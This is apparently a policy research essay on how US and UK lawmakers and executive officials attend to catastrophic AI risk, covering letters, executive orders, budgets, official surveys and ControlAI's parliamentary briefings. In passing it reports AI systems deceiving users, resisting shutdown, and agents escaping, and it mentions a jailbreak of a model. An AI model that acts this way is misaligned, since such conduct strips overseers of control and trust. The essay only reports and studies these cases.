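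Signing required little of members, who asked for a staff briefing within 30 days and a written answer within 45, neither of which took up time on the House floor. By September some members were asking for more. Solender (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 11 September that a letter had urged Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the House recess because AI required "urgent action". This is stronger evidence that members saw AI as a priority, since they would have given up campaigning time less than two months before an election. Five days later, Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) announced a similar appeal to House leaders. On 24 September the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a group of House members from both parties, urged President Trump, who was meeting Xi Jinping, to seek coordination with China on testing AI systems and reporting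 incidents.

State legislators write such letters too. In March, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published one from lawmakers who described themselves as supporters of the president's AI policy. The lawmakers objected to federal officials pressing Utah and other states to drop bills on risks at leading AI labs, among other subjects. Because they were defending their own legislation against a president they supported, their letter is better evidence of conviction than a request for a briefing would be.

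### What silence can mean

A lawmaker who has said nothing about catastrophic risk may be unaware of it, may have found the argument for it unconvincing, or may be worried but unwilling to say so. Public statements can't show which is true, but other evidence could.

| Reason for silence | Likely answer in an anonymous survey | Likely effect of a good briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | "Don't know" | The member's view may change |
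| Unconvinced | Little concern | Little change |
| Worried but unwilling to say so | Strong concern | Little change in public |

Most members have spoken about AI. In the January study, 363 had said something substantial about it without appearing to take AGI seriously. They know that AI is a political issue, so if they are unaware of anything, it is the argument about catastrophe in particular. The 151 members without quotes are the most likely to have given AI little thought, though the search may have missed statements by some of them.

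The best evidence of unawareness in these surveys comes from the local officials. Across the 2022 and 2023 waves, 52% told Hatz and colleagues that they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they did. The share of members of Congress who feel underinformed today is probably lower, because they have more staff and easier access to experts, and there have been three more years of news. The signatures that the campaign group ControlAI gathered from British politicians are also evidence of how aware lawmakers are.

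Some members have clearly thought about AI and are unconvinced that it calls for government action. Representative Tom McClintock, a California Republican, told NOTUS that AI could transform everyone's quality of life and that "the less government is involved in this, the better." But he was not asked about catastrophe, and he might fear one and still expect the government to make it worse.

The NOTUS database offers the most direct evidence of unwillingness. After the emails went out, press staff for Democrats whom the journalist had listed as critical of AI anxiously called and messaged her, and she moved about a dozen of the members to "mixed". Without those changes, close to 70% of the Democrats would have counted as critical. One of those moved was Dave Min, who had warned at a roundtable in April of "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI. His office now sent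 a statement that called the innovation "exciting in so many ways" before mentioning the dangers. The only Republican request for a change came from an aide who wanted a member listed as more positive.

So some Democrats were more critical of AI when they spoke about it than when they considered how the label "critical" would look. An expert at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggested to the journalist that the AI industry's campaign money affects lawmakers. The lawmakers may also have believed, reasonably, that "critical" was too crude a word. They were reluctant to seem hostile to AI, which is different from hiding a fear of extinction.

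Representative Seth Magaziner recalled a private conversation with Nancy Pelosi from when he arrived in Congress, around the start of 2023. He asked what she hoped to do after stepping down as the Democrats' leader in the House, and she answered that AI was the most important issue Congress would face. Pelosi is not among the 21 names on the January list. In this conversation she ranked AI above other issues, which lawmakers almost never do in public statements about AI. However, she was talking about AI in general, and Magaziner told the story more than three years later.

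## Measuring attention in the executive branch

A president holds no hearings and introduces no bills, so measuring the executive's attention requires other indicators: orders, strategies, budgets, the staffing of the bodies that test AI, leaders' speeches, and surveys of officials. These indicators reflect very different amounts of effort. A speech takes little time and has no legal force. An executive order, a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, can take weeks of bargaining between departments, but the next president can revoke it in a day. A rule that companies must obey takes the most effort, because officials have to draft it, defend it in court and enforce it.

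Totals are less informative for the executive branch than for Congress, because one president's change of mind can reverse the branch's whole record, while one senator's barely changes a count of 535 members.

### What presidents ordered, 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden's order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), dealt explicitly with catastrophic risk. It singled out large general models that could seriously endanger security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by enabling powerful cyberattacks, or by permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Developers of such models had to report their safety tests to the government, including any tests of whether a model could copy itself.

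Biden's executive order on AI filled 36 pages, but only one of its eight principles was about safety and security. The others covered innovation, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. The order's length is therefore a poor measure of how much Biden's staff worried about catastrophe.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He later attributed the revocation to his AI order of 23 January, but the legal database Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* traces it to an earlier order, which lists the revoked order as item (ggg), the 59th. Because Trump cancelled dozens of his predecessor's orders at once, the revocation does not necessarily show that he had weighed the dangers of AI.

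The two-page order of 23 January, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is better evidence because it concerns only AI. In it, Trump made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy and told officials to undo any work under Biden's order that conflicted with this aim. He did not mention catastrophic risk. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The administration then renamed the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

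*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, does not contain the phrase "AI safety," as the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* points out. Officials had stopped using the term but kept some of the work, which a search for the phrase would miss. The plan has sections on AI control, interpretability (understanding how models work inside), evaluating national security risks in frontier models, and biosecurity. On the plan's official page, two of the 15 headings under innovation concern control or evaluation. The plan mainly gave tasks to the government, however, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies it that way.

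In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which he wanted to replace with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the "onerous" ones and make the states concerned ineligible for some broadband money (Federal Register, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them. The draft had to spare state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. That list leaves out laws on catastrophic risk, such as California's SB 53. The order is strong evidence that Trump disliked state regulation, but he could have signed it whether he thought a catastrophe was likely, unlikely or not worth thinking about.

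### What changed in June 2026

Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May 2026. He postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed on 2 June was weaker. It cut the government's review period to 30 days, from 90 in the original proposal (the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

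Taft describes the order as inviting companies to submit models for review before public release, but the text published in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is more limited. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Much of the rest of the order concerns the security of computer systems, especially the government's own.

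| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What developers do | Report to the government, compulsorily | Give early access, if they choose |
| Which models | At first, those that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train (10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences) | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability |
| Dangers to test for | Biological weapons, software flaws, influence on events, self-replication | Cyberattacks |
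| Power to block a release | None | None, and the order does not authorize compulsory licensing |

Lau, Frame and Lennett wrote in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the June order, though voluntary, "exceeded any prior federal intervention in the AI industry". That claim is hard to reconcile with the compulsory reports of 2023, and it better describes the weeks after the order.

About two weeks after the signing, the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The head of Amazon had reportedly warned the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, of a jailbreak in Fable 5, a way around its safeguards. Senior officials asked Amodei to withdraw the models, but he refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawal. After the controls took effect, Anthropic shut off public access worldwide because it could not tell in real time which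 users were foreign. On 26 June the Commerce Department let roughly 100 vetted companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Near the end of the month, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models, and OpenAI did so although it had not planned to.

In both cases the government was more cautious about a release than the company that had built the model, which doesn't fit a simple picture of a worried industry and a complacent state. Amodei objected to officials using government power without published rules, not to the power itself. Earlier that month he had proposed compulsory outside testing that would let governments block dangerous models, including over loss of control.

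The administration's attention was also narrow. The order was about cyberattacks and the dispute with Anthropic began with a jailbreak, so neither was about AI escaping human control. A large cyberattack could be catastrophic, so June counts as a rise at level 2 that reached the edge of level 3. In the same month Trump signed a national security memorandum in which he told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, called the emerging abilities of frontier AI "akin to digital nuclear weapons" while arguing that the agency needed to use such systems. A researcher who counted alarming phrases would have misclassified him as worried about AI.

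It may also have become harder to see what the government knows. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing results from its tests of frontier models (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). If the reports were right, a measure based on CAISI's publications would show the administration's attention falling even if the testing continued as before.

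### Trump's answer to the September appeals

On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" while insisting that he was not playing down the risk (ABC7 San Francisco, *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk*, 2026). He claimed that he was himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026) and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

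These remarks are inconsistent, since "hoax" implies there is no danger, while a guardrail is useful only if there is one. They do show that he rejected new limits on AI, which mattered well beyond the White House because the Speaker of the House largely deferred to him. But they are poor evidence that the executive branch as a whole was ignoring the risk, because less than three months earlier his own officials had forced two models off the public market.

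### Money and staff

Budgets are harder to interpret than speeches as a measure of attention, but they take more work to produce. In the spending law for 2026, Congress gave $1.85 billion to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Of this, $55 million was for AI, including $10 million for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). CAISI's share was about 0.5% of NIST's money. The think tank IFP, which wants CAISI to grow, argues that the price of one F-35A fighter jet would pay for the capacity CAISI needs.

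That figure reflects what Congress agreed to. The administration's request for the following year shows what it wants. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) lists an increase for CAISI from $11.0 million to $28.0 million and a cut to NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. A request to more than double CAISI's funding while cutting the laboratory programmes is a sign that the administration considers CAISI a priority.

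However, the stated purpose of the increase is faster innovation, wider adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". This is attention at level 1. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's five areas of focus: adoption at home, adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list does not include loss of control. Some of the money might still pay for tests of dangerous abilities, so the label on a budget line can overstate or understate attention to risk.

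Staff numbers are also an imperfect measure of attention to AI risk. NIST's information technology director told CyberScoop that the agency had lost more than 700 positions since Trump took office. The director's own laboratory had lost about 89 people, leaving 289. CAISI is a separate unit, and the losses came through resignations and other departures across the whole agency. They reduce what NIST can do about AI, but they could have happened without anyone deciding that AI risk was unimportant.

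### What national security officials think

Orders and budgets show what an institution does, but the people inside it may see things differently. The best evidence of their views comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published in September in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). In the foreword, the institute's chief executive and a retired air force general say they feared the national conversation about AI was "breathless in industry, ponderous in government".

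The team sent 350 invitations through professional networks and referrals from earlier participants. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed the survey, and each could accept $150 for doing so. Of these, 87% were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. Of that group, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported and partnered on the project.

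| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| When AGI-like systems will arrive | Median 2032; 80% expect them by 2035 |
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents put it at 10% or more |
| Speed of development against safety | 38% balanced, 32% towards safety, 29% towards speed |

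The respondents thought losing control of AI was much more likely than mass death. Most put the chance of a catastrophe below 5%, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many of them must therefore imagine AI escaping human control without killing millions, perhaps because people gradually hand over decisions. The 33% figure does not measure officials' fear of catastrophe.

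The institute has misreported that figure. On its summary page for the survey, it reports that 33% of respondents expect loss of control within ten years, but 33% was the median probability respondents gave. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, which is inconsistent with a median of 33%. According to the foreword, a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or about 34 people, which is 31% of the full sample.

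When respondents had to choose the three greatest threats from AI to national security, 72% included deliberate misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included disinformation. People gradually ceding agency to AI, the option closest to loss of control, was chosen by 39%, the same share as security flaws in AI systems. This question measures salience better than the probabilities do because it forced respondents to choose among threats.

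Officials in this sample are more concerned about AI risk than their institutions appear to be. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Only 29% of the respondents leaned towards speed, and 2% did so strongly. Just 10% wanted the government to prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the frontier developers are trying to build.

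The survey's main weakness is its sample. More than 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they had thought about these questions far more than a typical official. People who worry about AI were probably also more willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes on a survey about it. If all 111 respondents answered the question on catastrophe, the 26% who gave odds of 10% or more were about 29 people. If none of the 239 people who did not take part would have given such odds, the share would be 8% of those invited. Even the invited group may be unrepresentative, because the institute sent the invitations through its own contacts. Former officials may also speak more freely than serving ones, and they no longer write policy.

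The survey shows that at least some people in the national security establishment take loss of control seriously, but it can't show what share of officials do. It closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped, so it doesn't capture any effect of the summer's incidents.

### Britain, from Sunak to Burnham

Britain has had three prime ministers since 2023, and their attention to catastrophic risk has varied nearly as much as that of American presidents. In a speech in October 2023, Rishi Sunak warned that humanity could, in the most extreme cases, lose control of AI completely, but he also said that Britain would not rush to regulate. The following week he hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising the potential for "serious, even catastrophic,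 harm". His government also set up an AI Safety Institute, building on a taskforce with £100 million of initial funding.

Keir Starmer's government promised in July 2024 to seek binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but did not introduce a bill. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute's testing continued, as testing did in Washington after a similar renaming. In August 2026 the institute published a report on its own security incident involving a frontier model.

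On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI may be close to improving itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. No American president has made loss of control so central to a public statement.

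None of this obliges a company to do anything. A parliamentary committee had called in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Cabinet committee will at least take up ministers' time, unlike a speech. Britain is far ahead of the United States on statements alone, but the Trump administration got two frontier models withdrawn in June 2026.

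## Testing whether lack of knowledge explains the gap

Many campaigners think lawmakers neglect catastrophic AI risk because they don't know enough about it. This could mean that lawmakers have never heard the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, or that they have heard it but lack the training, advisers or time to judge whether it is right.

If the gap exists because lawmakers haven't heard the argument about AI risk, a briefing should leave many of them more concerned than similar colleagues who weren't briefed. If it exists because they can't assess the argument, members with technical training should worry more than others, and legislatures with more expert staff should give the risk more attention. These last two predictions assume that people who understand AI find the argument convincing. If they don't, more expertise would lower concern.

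### What British lawmakers did after a briefing

Most of the evidence on briefings comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) names an "awareness gap" as the first obstacle to such a ban. The group began briefing British lawmakers systematically in November 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that by mid-May 2025 its policy adviser had briefed more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About one in three of them then backed the group's statement.

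The number of supporters passed 100 by February 2026, as García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports. It was still "more than 125" at the end of July, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

García Martínez judged that 80–85% of the members she met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used a chatbot for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. One aide thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones. A member assumed that a company's board would stop any AI system that posed unacceptable risks. Others were very surprised to learn that AI systems deceive users or resist being shut down without any engineer programming them to. García Martínez also quotes an American advocate who, in February 2025, met a member of Congress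 who didn't know that people can't simply look inside a language model and read how it works.

These reports support the first version of the explanation, with two reservations. The 80–85% figure is one campaigner's impression, and no one tested the members. It also describes familiarity with AI rather than awareness of its risks, and a member who uses chatbots badly may still have read about extinction in a newspaper. Andrea gives more relevant evidence, reporting that ControlAI often meets lawmakers who had never heard of the risks of superintelligence, but doesn't say how many.

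### What a signature shows

The statement has three parts. The first notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing extinction risk a global priority, which is true whether or not the signer agrees with them. The second says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third calls on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. Starmer's government had made that promise, so a Labour member could sign out of loyalty to party policy. The statement does not mention a ban on superintelligence, although ControlAI wants one.

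Signing takes "a quick email", according to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, but it carries political risk. Aides and MPs who saw an early version told García Martínez that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 members later did. That is good evidence that the subject is less politically risky than politicians assumed, but weaker evidence that the signers consider it a high priority. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that leading companies were racing towards something that could threaten humanity's existence. She also complained that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and named investment in British AI as one of her two measures of success.

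Some supporters have done more than sign. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza reports that the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, and that the campaign's briefings had led to 20 public statements on extinction risk by May. In Canada, one ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and this work led to several parliamentary hearings. Debates and hearings take up scarce time, so they are better evidence than an email that lawmakers treat the issue as a priority.

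The post by lgonza and a co-author evaluates the British campaign against eight others. Both writers disclose that they belong to the Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI commented on a draft. They conclude that ControlAI recruited lawmakers about as fast as the quickest campaigns they found, with roughly three staff and none of the insider contacts or public support that the others started with.

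That conclusion depends on who counts as a lawmaker. Of the 125 supporters on 5 May 2026, 32 were members of the devolved legislatures and about half of the other 93 were in the House of Lords, which leaves around 46 MPs. The last column below gives the rates for MPs alone.

| Campaign | What it asked members to back | Supporters per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Its statement on AI | 94 | about 35 |
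| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 45 | about 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 118 | 118 |

Among MPs, ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. As lgonza stresses, its record is still impressive for a tiny team with an unfamiliar subject. But a campaign's speed depends on its staff, what it asks for, the news and what members already knew, so even a correct ranking would be weak evidence about the cause of the gap.

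### Why the briefings are not an experiment

ControlAI contacted lawmakers and briefed those who accepted. García Martínez first looked for members interested in AI and later widened the search. By February 2026 she had held 140 introductory briefings. MPs made up 42% of the sample, or at most 59 people, which is 9% of the House of Commons. The rest may have been busy, uninterested or already sceptical, so the responses of the MPs who were briefed are a poor guide to how the others would respond.

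The campaign also had no comparison group. AI was in the news throughout, and García Martínez herself attributes part of the change to deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. Some members would have come to the same view without meeting anyone from ControlAI.

Many signers may not have needed a briefing. According to lgonza, 48.5% of the members who were not supporters before a meeting signed after it. If each of the 160 or so meetings was with one such member, about 78 signatures came from briefings and about 47 from people who signed by email or before their meeting started. Emails from constituents account for only five to ten signatures. The split is rough because some meetings may have included several members and others were follow-ups.

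Lack of knowledge alone does not easily explain why the success rate rose from one in three to nearly one in two. A member who lacks only information should be about as easy to persuade when ten colleagues have signed as when a hundred have. García Martínez found the first ten signatures the hardest to get, because taking a stance seemed riskier then, and recruitment became easier after 40 or 50. So members held back partly because they were reluctant to stand alone. But signatures can also provide information, since a busy member can infer from one that a colleague they trust has looked into the matter.

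The signatures don't support another claim she made in early 2026, that the message was spreading "faster and faster". ControlAI had more than 110 by the end of January and 125 on 5 May, a gain of about five a month, compared with an average of nearly eight over the whole campaign. The group may have turned to other work, or the members who were easiest to persuade may have signed first, in which case the early success rates exaggerate how well briefings would work on the rest.

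### What randomised briefings have found

Political scientists have tested briefings on other subjects in experiments. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four, run in two US state legislatures. The first, which most closely resembles ControlAI's meetings, took place in 2016 in the lower house of a southern state, with 81 legislators and 16 bills on veterans. The researchers randomly assigned legislators to a briefing from a citizen advocate, a briefing from a staffer, or no briefing. The advocate was a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well, and the staffer worked for the legislature's veterans' caucus. The advocate met 22 of his 24 legislators face to face and the staffer met 25 of his 29. Both gave the same information on four bills per legislator. The researchers then checked which bills each legislator cosponsored.

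| Who explained the bill | Share of cases in which the legislator cosponsored it |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.3% |
| The advocate | 13.5% |
| The staffer | 26.7% |

Given the first row, the advocate appears to have achieved nothing, although without that row he could have reported that about one briefing in seven won a cosponsor. The staffer did better, but his true effect was probably closer to four points than ten, because by chance he had more of the popular bills to explain. In the other three experiments, a college lobbyist and the head of a trade association sent legislators information about education funding, and support did not rise detectably.

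Camp and colleagues conclude that information can change legislators' positions, but that legislators are wary of it when it comes from lobbyists. If this carries over to AI, lawmakers may need to hear the argument from someone with no stake in it, which rules out ControlAI. The parallel is loose because the advocate met only 22 legislators, and because veterans' benefits are a familiar subject, which leaves less room to change minds than a first briefing on superintelligence does.

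Briefings also seem to work best on people who are already inclined to agree. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, found that information raised legislators' support on average, mostly for bills that fitted their ideology. Persuading members may also do little to change the law. *Caucus Conversations Double Lawmaker Support, But Bills Rarely Change* summarises two later experiments by Zelizer on discussion among legislators.

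A trial on AI risk could use the same method. Researchers would randomly divide all 650 MPs, or all members of the US House, into three groups before sending any invitations. A campaigner would brief the first group, and a neutral official, such as a parliamentary researcher, would give the second the same briefing. The third would be briefed after the trial. Zelizer (2019) found in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* that positions spread between legislators, so the researchers should assign close colleagues to the same group. Otherwise briefed members would persuade unbriefed ones and hide the briefing's effect.

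Six months later, all three groups would answer an anonymous survey that included the UCL team's question about the one thing that most worries them. The researchers would also count costly actions, such as sponsoring a bill. They would compare everyone invited with everyone not invited, including those who declined, so that the most interested members could not distort the result. The expected difference is then:

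difference between groups = share who accept × effect on those who attend

Suppose each group has 200 members, 5% of members would act without a briefing, and a briefing raises that by 33 points among those who attend. If 40% accept the invitation, the groups would differ by about 13 points, well above the six or so that chance could produce. If only 10% accept, they would differ by about three points, which is less than the five that chance could produce. The trial would therefore need an inviter whom most members would agree to see.

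| Result | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Both briefings raise concern and action | Members had not met the argument |
| Only the official's briefing works | They distrust campaigners |
| Concern rises but action does not | They rank other subjects higher or see nothing to do |
| Nothing changes | They knew the argument already, or it did not convince them |

### How many have never had the conversation

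The boldest claim that lack of knowledge explains the gap comes from *The bottleneck is political will, not research*, a forum post by the director of a French think tank. The director estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and calls this the main reason they are not worried. The director has an interest in this claim because the think tank's work is to hold such conversations, and advises readers in the post to discount the estimate accordingly.

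It also combines two claims. The first, about how many have had the conversation, is plausible but hard to check, since nobody has a list of the people or a record of their meetings. The second, about why they are not worried, does not follow from the first, because people who had the conversation might be just as calm afterwards. The director has met some of them. After Anthropic disclosed Mythos, officials still asked whether it was all hype.

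The post's most concrete evidence is a count of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, of which fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned existential risk. A reader pointed out that about 7% raised something like loss of control, so the subject was rare, but less rare than the first figure suggests. Most of the submissions came from organisations, which may have avoided the subject for tactical reasons. The director describes think tanks that discuss extinction freely in private but leave it out of their public documents.

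The two advocates of more briefings disagree about how much a single briefing can achieve. ControlAI reports winning over nearly half of the people it meets. The French director expects a single half-hour with a minister's chief of staff to achieve almost nothing, and argues for having independent people repeat the message. If the director is right, many of ControlAI's signers were probably close to agreeing before the meeting.

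### Technical training and advice

Congress once had its own technology experts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which had about 140 staff when the new Republican majority cut off its funding in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has since taken over part of the work. House committees also have far fewer staff than in the 1970s. If the median aide still stays about three years, around half of today's aides arrived after the Senate's closed AI forums of 2023, and much of what staff learned from briefings at that time has been lost through turnover.

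Lawmakers rely on industry lobbyists for AI expertise because think tanks, non-profits and universities struggle to keep up, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. García Martínez heard something similar from members of the British Parliament, who often meet technology firms that talk about AI's benefits.

Legislatures do lack capacity, but this doesn't explain the differences between them well. Britain's Parliament still has its own science and technology office, but García Martínez found most members poorly informed. British MPs typically have three to five staff and some peers have none, compared with about 15 for a member of the US House, yet dozens of them signed a statement about extinction. The problem also isn't limited to AI. In a 2024 Nature survey on science advice, 80% of respondents thought policymakers lack sufficient understanding.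 A general shortage of expertise can explain slow work on every technical subject, but not why AI would fare worse than the others.

Individual members provide a sharper test of the prediction. Bill Foster was a particle physicist, Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer began studying machine learning at a university while serving in Congress. The January 2026 scoring marked all three as worried about more than China, but only 11 of the other 532 members (2%), so the prediction seems to hold.

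However, these three are well known as technical members partly because they talk about AI, which makes them a poor sample. Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, was not on the list. Beyer's interest in AI came before his training. A fair test would list every member with a science or engineering degree before looking at any scores. Most of the 14 probably have no such background, since Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and Nathaniel Moran are all lawyers.

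A few trained members may still have influence beyond their own votes. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes research in which lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues. Obernolte, Lieu and Beyer have each sponsored or helped to release bills on frontier AI, so expertise may affect who writes the bills more than how many members worry about AI risk.

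### People who know and are not moved

Knowledge does not reliably produce concern. AI researchers understand the technology better than any legislator, yet few name existential risk as their main worry. Lawmakers also hear from informed sceptics. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who dismisses fears of extinction, spoke to a British parliamentary group on AI in January 2026 (CMS, *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), the same month as the two debates in the Lords. If a member heard both sides and remained unconcerned, lack of knowledge does not explain why.

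Accepting the risk does not reliably produce action either. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told a security conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and had to be avoided no matter what. His government introduced no bill on the subject. Blumenthal also knew of the calls for a pause in 2023 but thought a pause was unrealistic. People in their positions did not lack information about the danger.

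Policymakers may have lacked practical measures to take. A parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what they could do, adding, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." Amodei concedes that when AI's radical effects still lay ahead, the right policies would have been hard to design "even if there had been the will to act".

In *Import AI 410*, Clark (2025) describes the problem from the policymaker's side. He imagines an official who is already dealing with a war in Europe, inflation and terrorist plots when a young researcher announces that something like a god will arrive within two years. If the official does everything the researcher asks, the best outcome is a delay to a disaster that most people had never heard of, and the researcher will call the official's efforts the bare minimum. Clark works for Anthropic, but his account is more credible than a complaint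 about ignorant politicians would be, because he is explaining why his own side's message fails.

Lawmakers now have more measures they can support. In March 2026 the MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, according to lgonza, though around 46 had signed ControlAI's statement by early May. If the signatories had lacked only a measure to support, more of them should have co-sponsored the amendment. But some may not have been asked, and members of the governing party often hesitate to amend the government's own bills. A similar test is possible in Congress, where members who accept the risk can now back the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act, or explain why none of them would work.

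## Testing whether voters' priorities explain the gap

One explanation for the gap is that legislators follow the issues that win and lose votes, and catastrophic AI risk has not been one of them. A member of Congress can take the risk seriously and still not act on it because voters aren't asking for action. The heads of AI companies don't stand for election, so voters' priorities don't limit how much attention they give the risk.

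If voters' priorities explain the gap, voters should rank catastrophic risk low even when they support rules against it, and candidates who campaign on AI should focus on harms that voters already feel. Lawmakers should also take up an AI issue quickly once they believe it affects how people vote.

### Support for rules and salience

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens from 17 February to 20 March and found that 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). Among Republicans, 53% said so. A YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 adult citizens, conducted between 31 March and 2 April, found that 75% wanted AI to be more regulated, including 48% who wanted it "much more regulated".

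The AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates AI safety rules, found even larger majorities when it polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Of those polled, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure it is dealt with. These two questions are more directly about catastrophic risk than the question about regulation in either of the other polls.

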